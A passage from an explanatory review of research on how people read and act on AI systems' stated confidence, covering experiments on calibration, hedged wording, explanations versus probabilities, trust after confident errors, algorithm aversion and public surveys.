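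It is also hard to tell from these records whether better confidence estimates would have prevented a particular harm. In Tempe, an earlier alert would have helped only if a distracted employee had responded to it, while automatic braking could have prevented the collision without her response. In some cases, even the software's involvement is uncertain. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed from the car's data whether FSD was active at impact.

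## Experiments on how people read a model's confidence

Unlike accident and court records, experiments can vary the signs of confidence in an answer and measure how that changes what people do. Most chatbots give no confidence figure unless a user asks for one, so people judge an answer by its wording, its length, how fast it arrives and what they already believe about AI.

### Model confidence and user confidence

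Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

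Each cell in the table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC. The last column covers answers whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104, 0.751 | 0.264, 0.589 | 0.150, 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154, 0.746 | 0.291, 0.602 | 0.225, 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141, 0.781 | 0.165, 0.593 | 0.111, 0.689 |

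Users given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated the two fairly well. Users were also overconfident, especially on the exam questions.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions evenly over the models' confidence levels, so participants saw more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample but on only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A participant who expected 85%, the correct figure for the larger sample, would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

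Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for other participants, and there was no evidence of a real difference.

### Wording and length

For 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. For all three models, participants were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. They also had more confidence in long explanations, which had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, than in short ones, which had a median of 34. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Across the three models, the average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with a statement of confidence and no explanation.

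The "matched wording" column in the table uses only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence using the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

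However, matched wording did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. When participants overrode either model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them. The task also gave them no way to abstain or look anything up, as a user should when an answer is doubtful under the accept-or-check rule.

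*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases, in a simulated trivia task that did not use real model answers. People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I am certain it's" 96%. The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses neither doubt nor certainty, so people may take the absence of doubt as a sign of moderate confidence. The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

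### Speed and reputation

People also attribute confidence to an AI system that expresses none. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The participants then watched another agent make the same kind of choice and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed. The researchers described the agent as either another person or a robot, but generated its behaviour in the same way in both cases.

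In seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each, people rated how confident AI and human agents were in their choices. The ratings depended on how hard the choice was, whether the agent got it right and how long it took. People also rated the AI agent as more confident than the human one, although the two behaved identically. This difference also appeared with general-knowledge questions but was weaker when the task was to identify emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about each agent's ability and found that these beliefs help cause the difference.

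The ratings don't directly measure trust, because an observer can think an agent is both confident and wrong. But Colombatto and Fleming report that perceived confidence also influenced how trustworthy people found an agent and how they worked with it. A chatbot answer with no confidence figure can therefore still affect trust, because users may assume their own figure based on AI's reputation.

The effect of speed is harder to predict. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes research showing that a fast answer can seem fluent and competent, but also that people rate a poem or a painting more highly when they hear that it took longer to make. Efendić and colleagues (2020) found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and relied on them less, because they assumed that prediction is easy for an algorithm. If chatbot users do the same, they could underrate models that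 reason before answering, which take longer but often have better calibrated confidence.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI advice affects people's decision whether to answer a question. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was almost always wrong on these questions.

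In the last three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives shares of all the questions.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Right answers, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2, no money | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
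| 3, no money | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, money | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, money | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2% on average over the last three experiments. In experiment 2, it also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People had to ask for the advice in the four earlier experiments, but in experiment 4 it appeared automatically, with much the same effect.

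The advice led some participants to give up right answers that they knew or could have worked out. In experiment 3 without money, participants answered 40% of the questions wrongly without AI and 87% with it. This 47-point rise matches a 30-point fall in "I don't know" answers plus a 17-point fall in right answers.

The payment rule is the same as the penalty of 1 in the experiments on guessing, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With money at stake in experiment 3, the average participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Participants asked for advice on fewer questions when money was at stake (4.53 of the six instead of 5.27), but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

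Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants used to models like GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered most of the same questions correctly, may reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments show how much people rely on an AI system when they have no evidence of its accuracy on the task, not how much harm AI advice does on balance.

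The researchers also did not vary how confident the advice sounded. The results therefore show the effect of having an answer available, which could be separate from the effect of its wording. The way people responded to hedging in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that "I'm not sure" would have reduced reliance here too, but nobody tested it on these questions.

### Explanations or probabilities

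An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, though it could also help people catch errors by exposing bad reasoning. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and people took longer to decide.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with probabilities in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They first had 27 students solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised the students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

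In two further experiments, groups of 20 students saw different kinds of information. One used the visual puzzles and the other logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table gives the main results. The first group's accuracy is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Task and information shown | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
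|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80 wrong predictions, while those who saw explanations corrected 13 of 80. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, the differences in error correction across the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055). Groups of 20 are small enough to miss a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the displays work equally well.

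The groups also differed in more than the display, which more participants would not fix. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the puzzles or the models' mistakes rather than the display.

Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, instead of the students' 60.5%, if the system had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Under this rule, the final answers would have matched 95.0% of the AI's right predictions but corrected only 31.2% of its wrong ones. All of the gain would therefore have come from following right predictions more often, and the students in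 this experiment lost more by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much.

On the logic questions, by contrast, participants who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any other display, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Showing probabilities did not improve accuracy over showing the prediction alone. ChatGPT-5 had stated these probabilities itself, and they were often very high for wrong answers.

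Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. The prompts may also have mattered, because the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to briefly explain each of the four options in the logic questions, but asked Claude only to justify its choice in the puzzles. People can compare the options when each one is explained, while an argument for a single answer mostly gives them reasons to accept it. Even with the better explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

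### Telling people how accurate a system is

A developer can also publish one accuracy figure for the whole system. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested this in a lie-detection experiment in which people could revise their first judgement after seeing AI advice. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy improved on their first judgements overall. Those who didn't know it relied on the AI more but did not improve significantly. People also relied less on a system they knew to be inaccurate, which protected them from poor advice.

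Like Model A's constant confidence, a single figure for the whole system does not show users which answers to doubt, and knowing that could help them a lot. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people classified cases as cancer or benign. Their first answers were right 53% of the time, while the AI was right on 12 of 15 cases. But more than half of the participants correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who followed the AI on every case except those two would get 14 of 15 right. To achieve this, a display would have to single out those two cases.

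### Whether calibration is the right target

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, argue that researchers tune uncertainty methods to metrics such as expected calibration error and the Brier score without checking whether the methods improve users' decisions. They reviewed 40 methods for language models and the 22 benchmarks on which at least two of those methods were tested. Fifteen of the benchmarks have a fixed list of answers, and none involves decisions with serious consequences. Only two have a realistic task and realistic questions that are hard enough that a person might want help.

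Devic and colleagues call for experiments that compare people who get no advice, advice alone, or advice with an uncertainty estimate. Such experiments seem to be rare. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants. Devic and colleagues also want more research on how people respond to different expressions of uncertainty, including the humanlike hedges that Kim and colleagues studied in 2024.

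The experiments above support part of this argument. Matching a model's wording to its confidence made users' estimates better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but users did not answer exam questions any better. Judged by ECE and AUROC alone, the change would have looked successful. It might also have improved users' answers if they had been able to consult a search engine or an expert.

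The metrics still matter despite these results. ChatGPT-5's high probabilities for wrong logic answers gave students little help in spotting errors, and better ranking might have made the display useful. The rule for the puzzles also shows that a confidence estimate can improve results without anyone reading it. Devic and colleagues accept that the usual metrics may already work for systems that abstain automatically. Their criticism applies best when a person has to interpret the estimate.

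In some cases, calibrated confidence figures may not be the best ones to show people. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. A proof by Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez (2023) also implies that calibration alone is not the best target when a person combines a model's prediction with their own judgement.

Exaggerated confidence could help because people often give too little weight to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although averaging the two views would have been more accurate. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and a calibrated model gives it 0.8. Averaging would give 0.65, but a user who moves a third of the way reaches only 0.6. If the model showed 0.95 instead, the same user would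 reach 0.65.

This correction works only if the designer knows how users will respond. A user who adopts the displayed figure of 0.95 would accept answers that they should have checked. Participants in the film experiments gave AI advice far more weight than that earlier research would predict, so exaggerated confidence would probably have made their decisions worse.

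## Trust after confident errors

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured how people judge one answer at a time. Someone who uses a model every day can also learn from its mistakes and come to trust it less. Confident errors can lower trust only if the user finds out about them, and many experiments ensure this by showing the right answer after every question.

### Five errors in a betting game

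*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to follow trust over 60 questions. Participants saw each question with a simulated AI system's answer and confidence. They decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then saw the result and won or lost the amount they had bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

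For the control group of 39 people, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 0.45 and 0.85 on right answers and between 0.20 and 0.55 on wrong ones. A second group of 30 saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 0.7 and 1, then 45 more questions like the first ten. A third group of 40 saw the same sequence, except that five right answers with confidence between 0.1 and 0.4 replaced the five confident errors.

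The group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, while the control group bet 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. After the five unusual questions, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, the third group earned 4.2, and the group that saw confident errors earned 4.0.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Later earnings, in cents | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
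|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 188 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 158 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 147 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 118 | 5.8 | 84% |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five errors, people eventually judged the system's answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet less, which cost them money. Someone who is right 90% of the time earns about 4.2 cents per question by betting 5.3 cents, and 8 cents by betting the full 10.

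The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the control answers calibrated, but every answer with a confidence above 0.55 was right, so the answers were not calibrated in the sense used so far. The confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96 calculated from the study design. Adding five confident errors lowers the AUROC to about 0.76 over the whole session, yet the paper reports almost the same expected calibration error for every group. A developer who monitored only expected calibration error would have missed the change that users reacted to.

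The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy, because the five confident errors came in a row and no group saw five errors in a row with low confidence. The third group's lower bets suggest that misleading confidence matters even when the answers are right, but accuracy may matter more. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated and observed accuracy substantially affected trust, while the confidence shown with each prediction had little effect.

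### Algorithm aversion

People reacted similarly to errors long before chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants forecast either the success of business students or the rank of US states by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study.

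In the four studies that tested this, people who had seen the model's forecasts and the true outcomes were less likely to choose the model than people who had not. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a person's forecasts did not consistently lower confidence in that person, although people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and nearly twice as large on the airline task. Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies.

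Researchers disagree about the reason. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people tend to assume algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggest that people will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of a nearly perfect one. Human forecasts vary more in accuracy, so both are more likely with a human forecaster.

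Other experiments found no aversion. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two. They did not react more harshly to the algorithm's mistakes than to the manager's. Logg and colleagues (2019) found cases of "algorithm appreciation", in which people relied more on an algorithm than on a person. Aversion therefore depends on the task. Participants in Dietvorst's studies did not see a confidence figure with each forecast, so those studies concern errors in general rather than confident errors.

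### Chatbots with a bad record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a newer series of experiments that used real chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

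| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: chatbot, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

Four wrong answers in a row reduced participants' reliance on a chatbot only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. In experiment 2, participants rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. Experiment 3 was a harder test because it ended with a question that participants had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, 48% of them still abandoned the right answer after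 talking with the always-wrong chatbot.

Trust started high and fell only when participants had evidence of errors. In experiment 4, a mixed record reduced trust in the chatbot far more than trust in human advisers, which resembles algorithm aversion. Yet participants still followed the chatbot with a mixed record at least as often as they followed the human advisers. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot, so the experiment did not purely compare trust in people with trust in machines. Of those with a chatbot, 94% guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI system.

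Jones and colleagues instructed the chatbots, GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, to argue as persuasively as possible for the assigned answer. They did not vary how confident the chatbots sounded, so the experiments show that feedback matters but not how much confident wording adds to the loss of trust.

### When users notice overconfidence

A more direct test keeps accuracy the same and changes only the displayed confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used this design with an AI system that identified cities in photographs. The system was right 70% of the time, and its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

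In the first experiment, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident system noticed that it was overconfident. As a group, the 42 trusted it about as much as other participants trusted the well-calibrated system, and they followed its wrong advice more often. Seeing the advice raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for people with the well-calibrated system.

In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants whether the system was overconfident and gave feedback on every practice task. 31 of 42 recognised the overconfidence. Their trust in the system's predictions averaged 4.42, compared with 5.22 in the first experiment, although the system was still 70% accurate. They followed less wrong advice but also ignored more right advice, so their final results did not significantly improve. Feedback alone doesn't explain the lower trust, because the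 group with the well-calibrated system also received it and their trust did not fall significantly.

This is the best evidence here that overconfidence itself can reduce trust. It also shows that the effect depends on people knowing the system is overconfident, and that they may then trust both its answers and its confidence figures less.

People can sometimes learn a better response. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge over 50 rounds whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence. They model the chance $v$ that a person gives the system of being right, after seeing confidence $c$, as

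$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in the confidence figure. With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the person believes the stated figure. Lowering $b$ by $\ln 3$ from there divides the odds by 3, so the person treats a stated 0.9 as 0.75 and a stated 0.6 as 0.33.

With an overconfident system, participants judged its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. By then they accepted 92% of its right answers and only 19% of its wrong ones, so they had learned to discount its confidence without rejecting all its answers. The conditions were unusually favourable because participants got immediate feedback, the bias never changed, and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge would have been correct 97% of the time. When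 the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant a likely error, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

### Two costs of lost trust

A user who stops trusting a model's high-confidence answers can lose many right ones. Suppose a model gives 80 of 100 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 72 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.5, and 10 of those are right. The model is somewhat overconfident, because its high-confidence answers are right 90% of the time rather than 95%. A user who rejects all 80 avoids 8 wrong answers but gives up 72 right ones.

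The user may also ignore correct warnings. A person who decides that the confidence figures mean nothing has no reason to treat the 20 doubtful answers differently from the rest. The table shows the loss from three ways of using the model if an error counts five times as much as a check.

| What the user does | Errors accepted | Answers checked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts high confidence, checks the rest | 8 | 20 | 60 |
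| Checks everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts everything | 18 | 0 | 90 |

People who stop trusting a model's uncertainty estimates and instead check every answer, or accept every answer, do worse than if they had kept using the estimates. False warnings can also damage trust. In the betting game, five needless expressions of doubt reduced later earnings almost as much as five confident errors did.

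Distrust is sometimes the right response, though. If an error is worse than having to do ten checks, the user in this example should check the 80 high-confidence answers too. A user who believed the stated confidence of 0.95 would wrongly accept them unless an error was worse than having to do 20 checks.

### What people say after a hallucination

Reports from users are more mixed than the betting results. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the 31% had not known about hallucinations before the survey and probably lost trust when it showed them an example. One participant had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Many trusted it for some purposes but not for others, such as important questions on subjects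 they didn't know.

The type of error may also matter. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, classified people's reactions to different errors. About 18% of reactions to hallucinations expressed distrust, compared with 9% for other factual errors. In another 20% of reactions to hallucinations, people made their future trust depend on how well the system performed.

A chatbot may keep its credibility by correcting itself. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that corrections changed people's beliefs equally well whether they came from the chatbot that made the error, a second chatbot or a web page, but the first chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. Participants took its admission as a sign of honesty, although some did not fully regain their earlier trust. Confident errors are the hardest to fix this way, because a model has to detect a mistake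 before it can correct it.

### Surveys of trust and use

Surveys can show whether distrust keeps people from using AI at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. About a quarter said they used chatbots daily, and 38% of employed adults used them for work tasks. The work figure combines all occupations, so it doesn't show whether doctors or lawyers, who may be better at spotting errors in their own fields, use chatbots at a different rate.

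According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% of adults in the Pew data used chatbots, while 59% distrusted companies and 67% distrusted the government to manage or regulate AI. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% of respondents trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. These results measure trust in institutions, so they are weak evidence of how much people trust chatbots' answers. A person can distrust OpenAI's motives and still believe ChatGPT's answer about a recipe.

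Such surveys also cannot isolate the effect of unreliable confidence. People may distrust AI because they have seen it make mistakes, read about accidents or fear losing their jobs. In the same data, 71% thought AI would make personal information less secure, a worry unrelated to calibration. The share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI also rose from 33% in mid-2023 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, although the question's wording changed slightly. Models changed over the same period, so a trend in trust could have several causes. People who distrust chatbots may also avoid them, and so have few chances to see confident errors or improvements.

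People may rely on AI most for the problems where they are least able to find its errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that AI use on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in checking the answers fell from 85.7% to 68.1%.

Many users also seem to check only some answers. The marketing firm Clear Spark Digital surveyed 2,127 US adults in April 2026, as reported by Q92.3 (2026). In the survey, 17.4% of users said they always checked the answers, although 78.5% of respondents had relied on an AI tool for a decision in their own lives. The sample was probably not typical of US adults, since only 2.4% had never used AI to find information, while about half of the adults in Pew's survey did not use chatbots.

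Even regular checking might reveal confident errors too slowly to have the effect seen in the betting game. If 5% of a model's answers are confident errors and a user checks one answer in ten at random, the user will find one such error in every 200 answers on average. Finding five would take about 1,000 answers, so the errors would be spread over weeks or months instead of coming one after another.
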